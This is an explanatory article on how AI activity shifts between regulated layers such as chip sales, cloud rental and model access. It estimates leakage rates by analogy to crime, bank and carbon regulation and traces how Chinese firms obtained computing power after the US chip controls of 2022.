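# How AI activity moves when only one layer is regulated: chips, cloud computing and model access

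## What are the layers of AI governance, and what does it mean for activity to move between them?

AI governance is the laws, licenses and company rules that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules apply at one stage of a supply chain. A chip maker designs and sells chips, a cloud provider puts them in a data center and rents out their computing power, a developer uses that power to train a model, and a model provider offers the finished model to users. Each stage where someone can regulate AI activity is called a layer. The four layers are chip sales, cloud rental, model development and model access.

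A rule at one layer can leave the others open. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese firms that could not buy these chips could often rent them in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center over the internet. Whether such a move defeats the rule depends on how much activity moves and how much the move costs.

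### The four layers

Governments usually regulate chip sales through export controls, which require sellers to get a license before shipping certain chips to certain buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and handles the licenses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why regulators like to work through computing power. First, training a large model takes physical infrastructure that draws a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Second, sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers. Third, regulators can count arithmetic operations, but they cannot easily measure the quality of an idea or a dataset.

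Rules on cloud rental typically require the provider to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who the customer is, who owns or controls it, and what it wants the computing power for. Banks have long had similar duties. A US executive order of October 2023 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, but a later order revoked it in January 2025.

Developers have duties that depend on how much computation they use in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The regulator relies on the developer's own figure for the computation, and Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means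 of checking such figures.

Access to a finished model depends mostly on private rules. A model provider's usage policy sets who may use the model and for what, and the provider can close the account of anyone who breaks it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a government rule for this layer, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It put an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

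One company can work at several layers. Google designs its own AI chips, rents them out, trains models on them and sells access to those models. A rule on cloud rental therefore applies to one part of Google's business and may not affect the rest.

### The routes open to one firm

Suppose a firm in Shanghai wants a language model that can analyze company accounts. It needs to train the model and then run it each time an analyst asks a question, and it can meet these two needs separately. A route is a way of getting the computing power or model capability the firm wants, and the firm has several.

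A firm can buy chips. Buying costs the most at the start, since the firm also needs a building, power, cooling and staff, but afterwards nobody else sees what it does with the hardware or can switch it off. To buy the best American chips, the firm needs a seller with a US license. Otherwise it can buy Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series.

The firm can rent remote access to chips, which means sending its data and programs over a network to chips that someone else owns, in China or abroad. Tan cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese technology company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. He says renting is good enough for training the most advanced models and for most commercial work, but autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need chips on site. Renting also makes the firm dependent on the provider, which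 knows who pays and already has billing records showing which chips the customer used and for how long.

A firm can skip training and use someone else's model through an API (application programming interface). The firm's software sends a question to the model, which runs on the provider's computers, and gets an answer back. The firm needs no AI chips of its own and usually pays by the amount of text. But it never holds the model's weights, and the provider can refuse it service or cut it off under the usage policy.

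A firm can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Running the model on hardware the firm owns or rents is called self-hosting, and no model provider can see or stop this use. The firm still needs chips to run the model, but someone else has already paid to train it.

Firms can combine these routes. The Shanghai firm might adapt an open-weight model on chips it rents in Malaysia, then run the adapted model on Chinese chips at home. If a rule blocked the rental in Malaysia, the firm could still combine the remaining routes in several ways.

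### How US rules choose their targets

Most of the rules in question are American and rest on a few legal terms. The first is Country Group D:5, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the list follows State Department notices, and the State Department's version prevails where the two differ. Macau is not in D:5, which is why the chip rules often name "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

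Whether a sale needs a license can turn on where the chip is going or on what the buyer will do with it. A destination control works by place. An end-use control works by purpose and can apply anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, contains one of each:

- Its destination control requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The stated reason is the risk of diversion, the passing of legally exported chips to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
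- Its end-use control requires a license for chips going to a data center in any country, if the exporter knows that the center will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in D:5 or Macau.

A shipment to Norway shows the difference. The destination alone triggers no license requirement. If the exporter knows that the Norwegian data center will rent a large block of chips to a company from Shanghai, the end use does. (The text of the rule has "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where other documents have "AI", because a presidential order changed the official term.)

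The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also looks at who the buyer is. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau has needed a license for advanced chips wherever in the world it operates. The requirement therefore covers a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore as well as the parent. BIS restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

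### Measuring computing power

Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them is a poor measure of computing capacity. One of two units that account for this is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates H100e from the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026.

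US export rules use total processing performance (TPP) instead. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number it works on. Chips usually perform about half as many operations when the numbers are twice as long, so TPP stays roughly the same at different bit lengths. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

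We can use that figure to convert legal thresholds into numbers of chips. The new end-use control applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (TPP summed across chips), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Dividing by 15,800 gives about 760 H100e, or roughly 1/20,000 of the world total above.

Both units measure theoretical speed. Real performance also depends on factors such as how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, so some US rules set a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

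### What counts as displacement

Displacement occurs when regulating one route causes activity to move to another. The displacement is between layers when the new route is at a different layer. A firm that rents chips because an export control stops it from buying them has moved from the chip layer to the cloud layer. A customer that buys its own hardware to avoid a cloud provider's know-your-customer (KYC) checks has moved the other way. A company that loses its API account and starts self-hosting has also changed routes.

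The difficult part of the definition is "because of the regulation." Many firms rent chips because they need them soon or lack the capital to build a data center. A Chinese company that rents in Malaysia to serve its Malaysian customers might have done so without any export controls. Only the computing power it would have bought without the controls counts as displaced, and no contract or shipping record shows how much that is.

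Three other things look like displacement between layers, and a regulator would respond to each of them differently.

Activity can also move within a layer, as when a firm buys a weaker chip that the rules permit. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved license applications for some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. A Chinese firm that buys H200s because it cannot get Blackwell chips is still buying chips, on terms set by BIS. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, an American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen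 its own remote users. The government can therefore see and limit how much computing power it lets through, which it cannot do for rentals that its rules do not cover.

Activity can also move between countries at the same layer. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can go to a provider elsewhere or split its work among several. Tan expected that if Washington restricted rentals only in foreign data centers, Chinese firms would consider renting inside the United States, where BIS has few powers because a chip sale to a company operating there is not an export. In both cases the activity stays at the cloud layer, so a control that applies in more countries could close the gap without touching any other layer. Some cases involve both kinds of movement. INF Tech's computing took place in Indonesia, but it got past the chip controls by renting. It would have needed a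 license to buy the same chips for a subsidiary in Jakarta.

Smuggling is a separate case because it breaks the chip rule. A trader declares a false buyer in Malaysia and sends the servers on to Shenzhen, where the receiving firm gets its chips by the route the rule was meant to close. The remedy is inspection and prosecution, though more inspectors would not have stopped a legal rental.

Much of the displacement has been legal. In May 2026 Tan described Chinese firms' rental deals as "perfectly legal", even for data centers on American soil. The November rule was meant to change this for data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its new end-use control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the aim is to stop firms from getting around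 the limits on physical shipments by computing remotely in third countries.

The legal status of the older deals is less settled than Tan's phrase suggests. Morrison Foerster warn that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule existed. The position on future access is somewhat clearer. A data center already supplying such a company with computing power above the threshold has 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue, even if the customer and the chips stay the same. If it continues without a license after that, it may face export restrictions.

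## When does moving to another route defeat a rule, and how is the loss measured?

A ban on chip sales can remove a lot of activity from the route it covers and still change little overall. The leakage rate is the share of the activity removed from the regulated route that reappears on other routes because of the rule.

Suppose a ban cuts a country's chip purchases by 100 units of computing power. Because of the ban, firms there rent 40 more units and smuggle 10 more. The leakage rate is (40 + 10) / 100, or 50%, and the country ends up with 50 units less than it would have had. At a rate of 100%, the ban would change how firms get their computing power but not how much they get. The rate can be negative if activity on the other routes falls too.

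The leakage rate counts every unit equally, although some displaced activity is more harmful. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a US Justice Department guide for police, calls displacement "benign" when the relocated crime does less harm than the original crime, and "malign" when it does more. We can sort the 50 displaced units in a similar way. A cloud provider that checks its customers can see who rents the 40 units and can cut them off, while nobody outside the buyer's circle sees the 10 smuggled units.

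The total may also be the wrong measure. A government that wants to prevent one particular training run needs to know whether a single actor can still gather enough computing power for it. At a leakage rate of 50%, the rule fails completely if the run needs 30 units and one firm can rent all 40, but succeeds completely if the run needs 60.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

The leakage rate is hard to measure because it includes only changes caused by the rule, and both rentals and purchases might have grown without it. The table below shows the same invented ban over time.

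| Route | Before the ban | After the ban | Same date, without the ban | Change due to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 200 | 150 | 250 | −100 |
| Rentals | 20 | 90 | 50 | +40 |
| Smuggling | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Total | 220 | 250 | 300 | −50 |

The ban leaves the country with 50 fewer units of computing power than it would have had without it. The first two columns of figures don't show this loss. In those columns, purchases fall by 50 while rentals and smuggling grow by 80, which looks like a leakage rate of 160%, and total computing power rises from 220 to 250, which makes the ban seem to have backfired.

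Researchers can't observe the figures in the "without the ban" column, so they have to estimate them, either from a similar group that the rule did not affect or from a model of what people would have done. The leakage rate is sensitive to that estimate. If rentals would have reached 80 without the ban instead of 50, the ban caused only 10 units of new rentals, and the leakage rate drops from 50% to 20%.

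### The cheapest open route

When a rule closes the route a firm was using, the simplest assumption is that the firm moves to the cheapest one left. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of computing power costs 100 to buy, 130 to rent, 180 to smuggle and 250 to get from domestic chips. If the firm treats all four routes as equally good, a set of controls raises its costs only by as much as it raises the cost of the cheapest available route.

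| Routes closed | Cheapest route left | Cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buying | 100 | 0 |
| Renting | Buying | 100 | 0 |
| Buying | Renting | 130 | 30 |
| Buying and smuggling | Renting | 130 | 30 |
| Buying and renting | Smuggling | 180 | 80 |
| Buying, renting and smuggling | Domestic chips | 250 | 150 |

(Smuggling is already illegal, so "closing" it means enforcing the law well enough that nothing gets through.)

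A ban on buying makes the firm lose 30. Adding perfect enforcement against smugglers doesn't increase the loss, because the firm was going to rent anyway. Adding a ban on renting increases the loss by 50, but that ban would have no effect by itself because the firm could still buy. The value of a control therefore depends on which others are already in place, and a government that judges each one separately will misjudge most of them.

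The added cost then has to change what the firm does. If renting costs 130 per unit, a firm that expects to earn 120 from each unit will give up when it can no longer buy, while a firm that expects to earn 150 will rent, pay the extra 30 and use as much computing power as before. So each firm in this simple model moves either everything or nothing. A leakage rate of 50% across the market would mean that half of the units firms could no longer buy were worth more than 130 each to them.

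### What slows or stops the move

In the opening example, 10 units went to smugglers although renting was cheaper. The simple model cannot explain this, because the cheapest-route argument strictly holds only while the cheapest route has spare capacity. Suppose foreign data centers have only 40 units to spare, while firms want 50 units even at a price of 180. The firms bid up the rent until it reaches 180, and at that price smugglers supply the last 10. Everyone still in the market now pays 180, so a ban only on buying has raised costs by 80, not 30. Enforcement against smugglers can now have an effect too, because it could remove up to 10 units.

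Routes also differ in what they can be used for. Tan's example was autonomous weapons, which need chips on site. A buyer with that need can't substitute renting at any price, so a ban on buying leaves it with smuggled or domestic chips. Smaller differences in quality work like a higher price. If rented chips do only four-fifths as much useful work for a customer, a price of 130 is effectively about 163.

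Moving to another route also takes time. Guerette points out that even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new territory or learn new methods, so crime falls at least in the near term. A firm that loses its chip supplier likewise has to find a data center, negotiate a contract and move its data. The leakage rate could be close to zero in the first month after a ban and well above half two years later, so any estimate of it should give the date it applies to.

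Legal risk raises the price of smuggling in particular. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to stop chip trafficking by authorizing chips over mobile networks, describes two American prosecutions. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China for almost three years through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business, accused in an indictment of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through the same two countries. Investigators built both cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the shipments. Arrests that late may deter other traders, but they do not recover the chips. Seizing shipments in transit would hurt the buyer more directly. If it paid in advance and lost one shipment in four, each unit that arrived would cost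 240 instead of 180.

Finally, some firms can afford to switch routes more easily than others. Renting abroad may take lawyers, a foreign subsidiary and somebody who knows the local providers. If that costs 3,000, a firm that rents 1,000 units pays an extra 3 per unit, and a firm that rents 20 pays an extra 150. The small firm gives up or buys domestic chips, while the large one rents abroad anyway. The rule then fails to stop the large firm, which is a problem if that is the firm the government is most worried about.

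A government can also change which route firms prefer by making one cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, suggests combining restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidized access. More activity would then stay where auditors can inspect it, though actors who want to avoid oversight would still leave. In the example, a supervised cloud priced at 120 would attract every firm that cares only about price and would otherwise rent at 130 from a provider that checks nothing.

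### Evidence from crime prevention

If displacement made rules at one layer useless, leakage rates would be close to 100%. Nobody has a long record of such rates for AI, but researchers in other fields have tested the same objection. When police improve security in one place, for example, they hear that criminals will just go somewhere else.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular kind of crime harder or less rewarding, for instance by tightening security at cash machines. Many of the evaluations looked for several forms of displacement, which gave 574 tests in all. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the project had not targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. One explanation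 is that offenders hear about a crackdown, do not know where it ends, and avoid a wider area than they need to.

Guerette also breaks the results down by type. The type most like a firm changing routes is probably an offender changing method while keeping the same aim. Evaluators looked for this 49 times and found it 11 times (22%).

The 26% figure is the share of tests in which evaluators saw signs of displacement, however small. It is not a leakage rate, which also depends on the size of the movement. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, displacement could not be compared with the gains in most of the studies, and many had weak designs. Guerette and Bowers could compare the two for movement between places in 13 studies. When crime did move, it moved by less on average than the project had cut it, so the leakage rate in those studies was typically below 100%.

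A large experiment in Bogotá gave a much worse result. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of increasing policing and municipal services on selected streets. Crime fell modestly there, but in most cases it appeared to move to neighboring streets. The results in the working-paper version ruled out a total reduction of more than 2–3%. Property crime moved most easily. Homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5% across the city, though the evidence is only suggestive. Blattman and colleagues suggest that people with a sustained motive go elsewhere, while extra police on the street may permanently prevent a crime of passion.

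The Bogotá evidence seems the better guide to AI. Much of the reassuring evidence concerns people who took an easy opportunity and stopped when it was no longer easy. Guerette expects more displacement from career offenders and people seeking money, and an AI company that has budgeted for a data center resembles them more than it resembles a casual shoplifter. Displaced crime also tends to stay close by because offenders prefer places they know, but a programmer in Shanghai can use chips in Indonesia about as easily as chips across town. And a burglar who switches streets is still committing burglary, whereas a firm that switched from buying chips to renting them was usually doing something legal, at least until November 2026.

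AI rules may also produce a diffusion of benefits. A cloud provider that is unsure how far a rule extends could turn away Chinese customers it is legally allowed to serve. An estimate that included only displacement would therefore understate the rule's effect.

### Evidence from bank lending

Bank regulation is a closer comparison, because the actors are companies and the routes around the rules are mostly legal. The United States regulates banks that take deposits much more strictly than "shadow banks", which lend without taking deposits. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) reports that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, while the rules for ordinary banks got tighter.

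Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because online lenders offered borrowers a more convenient service, and the table above has no column for this. To isolate the effect of regulation, Buchak and colleagues used four increases in regulatory burden that hit some parts of the country harder than others, including higher capital requirements (the share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners). Banks pulled back most where the burden rose most, and shadow banks "partially filled these gaps". Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the market. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019), a lecture by one of the team, explains that they held technology at its 2008 level and let only the regulations change, then did the reverse. They attribute about 60% of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

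The 60% is the share of the growth on the unregulated route that the rules caused, not a leakage rate. In the invented ban above, rentals grew by 70 and the ban caused 40 of that, so the corresponding share was 57%, while the leakage rate was 50%. To convert the 60% into a leakage rate, we also need to know how much lending the rules took away from the banks.

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) measures leakage from bank capital requirements in the UK. The regulator set a separate requirement for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%, but branches of foreign banks were exempt. It based its decisions largely on how a bank was organized and run, so changes in the requirements provide some evidence of cause and effect. When the regulator raised requirements for the banks that served a particular mix of industries, those banks lent less, and foreign branches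 serving the same industries lent more, making up for about one-third of the cut.

The leakage rate can be far higher. Seru reports a simulation in which US regulators raise the capital requirement from 6% to 7.5%. Banks reduce the home loans that they make and keep by $242 billion. But they make $215 billion more in loans that they immediately sell, and shadow banks lend another $14 billion, so total lending falls by only $13 billion. The leakage rate is 95% if we count every replacement, but 6% if we count only the lending that moved to a different kind of lender. Most of the replacement lending came from the same banks, which sold loans instead of keeping them, much as a firm that cannot buy chips may rent them.

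In the simulation, banks' jumbo lending fell by $38 billion and nobody replaced it. Jumbo loans are home loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, to buy. They are hard to sell, so the lender generally has to keep them. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, found the same limit in market data. Shadow banks replace ordinary banks in loans that are easy to sell, but struggle with loans that the lender has to keep. For AI, this suggests identifying which uses of computing power have no good substitute for owning the chips, because a ban on chip sales would work best for those uses.

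These figures probably can't be applied directly to computing. Aiyar and colleagues expected foreign lenders without a local branch to be poor substitutes, because lending takes knowledge of the borrower that is hard to get from a distance. Renting out chips takes much less knowledge of the customer, so leakage across borders could be greater. Bank regulators also changed their rules by different amounts for different banks and places, which let researchers compare the effects. The American chip controls of 2022 applied to all of China at once, so there is no unaffected group of Chinese firms to compare against. There is also no public register of computing contracts like the American records of home loans.

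### Evidence from carbon policy

Climate economists call it "carbon leakage" when a country makes its companies pay for their emissions and emissions then rise elsewhere, for instance because steel production moves abroad. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews the evidence on schemes in which companies buy and sell permits to emit. Across 25 modeling studies, the average leakage rate was about 27%, so for every 100 tons a scheme cut, other places emitted about 27 more. The estimates ranged from −8% to 90%, partly because models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models.

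Those are mostly predictions. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage rates from trade data for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was around 3% and the average 14%. The average was higher because a minority of cases had heavy leakage, especially in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals. An average rate for chip controls could hide a similar split between firms that can move easily and those that cannot.

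In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the leakage rate fell by about 4.7 percentage points for each additional tenth of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. One study in the review estimated that leakage through loss of competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. One large gap in coverage can therefore account for nearly all of the leakage, as we would expect from the cheapest-route argument. A later section discusses which gaps to close for AI, and in what combination.

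The low leakage rates for manufacturing don't show that leakage would be low for computing power. To leave, a steelmaker has to build a new plant and ship a heavy product back. Electricity is a closer comparison, because a buyer can switch to a supplier in another state over existing wires. Chen and colleagues report that studies of how US schemes worked in practice found leakage through interstate electricity trade. Carbon schemes also raise the cost of an activity without forbidding it, so many companies pay rather than move. And a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the net total is the right measure, whereas with computing power it matters who has it and whether anyone can see what they do with it.

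Over a longer period, a carbon price may become more effective and a chip ban less so. A carbon price encourages companies to develop cleaner technology, which other countries then adopt, and this is one reason some estimates of leakage are negative. A ban on chip sales gives the target country's own chip makers customers they would not otherwise have had. If this helps them cut the cost of a domestic unit from 250 to 170, closing the buying, renting and smuggling routes together would raise a firm's costs by 70 instead of 150.

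## How did Chinese firms get computing power after the 2022 chip controls?

Between October 2022 and May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its chip rules for China about once a year. Chinese firms adjusted each time, and smuggling continued throughout. The table shows the main steps.

| Date | What changed in Washington | What stayed legal | Where demand went |
|---|---|---|---|
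| October 2022 | BIS stops sales of the A100 and H100 to China | Slightly altered chips (A800, H800), renting, buying through foreign subsidiaries | All of these |
| November 2023 | BIS stops sales of the A800 and H800, and of advanced chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries anywhere | A much weaker chip (H20), renting | H20s at home, better chips rented abroad |
| April 2025 | BIS stops sales of the H20 | Renting | Data centers in Southeast Asia |
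| May 2025 | BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule before companies have to comply | Renting | Rentals, and purchases by subsidiaries that some sellers apparently thought legal |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licenses for the H200 | Renting, licensed H200s | Mostly rentals, because Beijing held up the H200s |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries need a license | Renting, licensed H200s | Rentals, until the rule of November 2026 |

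### The A800 and the first rentals

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license to sell advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. It stopped sales of Nvidia's two best chips, the A100 and H100. But it covered only chips that were fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This transfer speed matters for training, which spreads work over many chips that must keep passing results to one another.

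Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. According to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, the A800 transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second, and at least two Chinese websites run by major server makers soon offered it. Nvidia later made a similar version of the H100, the H800. Both did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals, so customers lost speed only when chips had to wait for each other's data. Chinese firms could therefore keep buying from Nvidia for another year with a fairly small loss of speed.

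Other firms rented A100s. *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, a summary of Financial Times reporting from early 2023, describes AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company that had bought A100s before the ban and charged $10 an hour for eight of them, or $1.25 per chip. Rentals like this passed existing chips between users without adding to the country's computing power. Chinese firms could get additional computing power by renting from abroad. An unnamed American company was offering them cloud access to A100s because its lawyers believed the export controls did not limit cloud computing.

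Two of the firms in that report had been looking for ways around American rules since an earlier blacklist cut them off in 2019. iFlytek, which makes voice-recognition software, paid other companies for access to A100s. SenseTime, which makes face-recognition software, bought hardware through subsidiaries that the rules did not cover, and said it complied with international trade standards. These firms had already found suppliers and set up companies, so the 2022 rule probably delayed them less than it delayed other firms.

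### Why renting was lawful

The American company's lawyers could point to a 2009 letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which told a company that had inquired that export rules generally did not apply to cloud computing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The rules apply when somebody ships or transmits goods, software or technology, whereas a provider of computing capacity sells a service.

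BIS also concluded that a provider is not the exporter of results that a customer computes and downloads, and that the provider has no duty to ask about the customer's nationality. The main exception was that a provider needed a license if it knew that its service would directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, or missiles in certain countries. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, a client note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarizes more opinions on cloud computing that BIS issued up to 2014. It reports, for instance, that BIS did not require providers to get licenses for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data.

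Under the 2022 controls, a company needed a license to send an A100 to Shanghai, but not to send data from Shanghai to an A100 in Singapore. BIS knew about the gap by October 2023, when it asked the public what rules it might need for customers who rent computing power to train large models, and how a provider could recognize such a customer. It did not act on the question at the time. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) confirms that the October 2023 rule put no restrictions on cloud providers.

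In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went a little further. Under its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), a company might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider that would train a model for a Chinese firm, but only if the company had "knowledge" that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Awareness of a high probability counted as knowledge, and BIS warned companies not to "self-blind". A model for shopping or office work still fell outside the requirement. Some press accounts made the statement sound broader. The Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025) described it as a warning to keep customers from training Chinese models on American chips.

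### The 2023 rule and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on November 17, 2023 and restricted the A800 and H800 chips. BIS stopped testing the speed of the link between chips and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). Data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed an export license. The A800, at about 5,000, was just above that threshold, and the H800 was far above it.

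BIS also introduced the headquarters requirement described earlier, which extends to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, and said it would normally refuse licenses for the sales it covers. The requirement depends on sellers knowing who ultimately owns the buyer, and in the same document BIS asked for comments on whether sellers could find this out.

BIS gave companies 30 days to prepare, explaining that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Some had already stockpiled after hearing rumors of the 2022 rule, which is how AI-Galaxy came to own A100s.

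Nvidia cut the processing power of its next chip for China, the H20, much further. Its total processing performance (TPP) was about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's. But it could read from its memory slightly faster than an H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a trained model answers questions. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, which gave firms that wanted to train large models a stronger reason than before to look abroad for computing power.

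Many companies were willing to rent computing power to Chinese firms. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google and Microsoft were offering to rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups. Smaller cloud providers in the United States, Europe and Asia did the same.

### April and May 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a license. A month later it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which might have restricted the main alternative.

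The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025, with three tiers of countries, according to Asia Times. Eighteen allies, including Japan, could import the best chips freely. About 120 countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, would have needed licenses or special approval and faced a cap on how many chips they could buy. China, Russia and a few others faced the tightest limits. The rule mostly controlled chip sales, but it could also have restricted cloud computing. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls under Biden, told Huang and Lin that foreign buyers would have had to accept security conditions, which could have included a ban on Chinese users.

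The Trump administration called the caps an unnecessary burden on American companies and considered the rule too broad and hard to enforce. Within about five weeks, it closed the last easy way to buy Nvidia's data-center chips in China and dropped the plan to limit their supply in the places where Chinese firms could rent them.

Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* relays a Financial Times report in which data center operators in Singapore said that Chinese demand for rentals had risen since April. Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly trained their leading models at least partly in Southeast Asia. The timing of the rise fits a move caused by the H20 curb, but demand would also have risen if Chinese AI companies were simply growing.

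Another cause was probably that some buyers were trying to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule's caps. According to Huang and Lin, Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Most of these orders must have come before the H20 curb, and all of the deliveries came before the administration dropped the caps. One Malaysian investor who put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers to lease recalled the managers saying that they should move "before the rules tighten up". If many buyers acted for this reason, announcing the rule increased the supply of chips for Chinese firms to rent, and the rule never took effect to reduce it.

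### The largest known rental deals

Journalists have traced a few deals in detail. Two of the prices in the table are what the operator paid for the servers, and the third is the rent.

| Customer | Operator and place | Chips | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About $100 million for the servers |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | Most of 15,000 B200 and B300 chips | More than $1.2 billion in rent |
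| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 chips (planned) | More than $2.5 billion for the servers |

In the INF Tech deal, two companies stood between Nvidia and the user. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, which bought them once it had INF Tech as a customer. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

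Inspur, a Chinese server company that the US put on its trade blacklist in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Aivres as Inspur's renamed American subsidiary and reports that federal investigators are looking into its exports through Southeast Asia. Inspur may therefore have profited from supplying chips that it could not buy itself.

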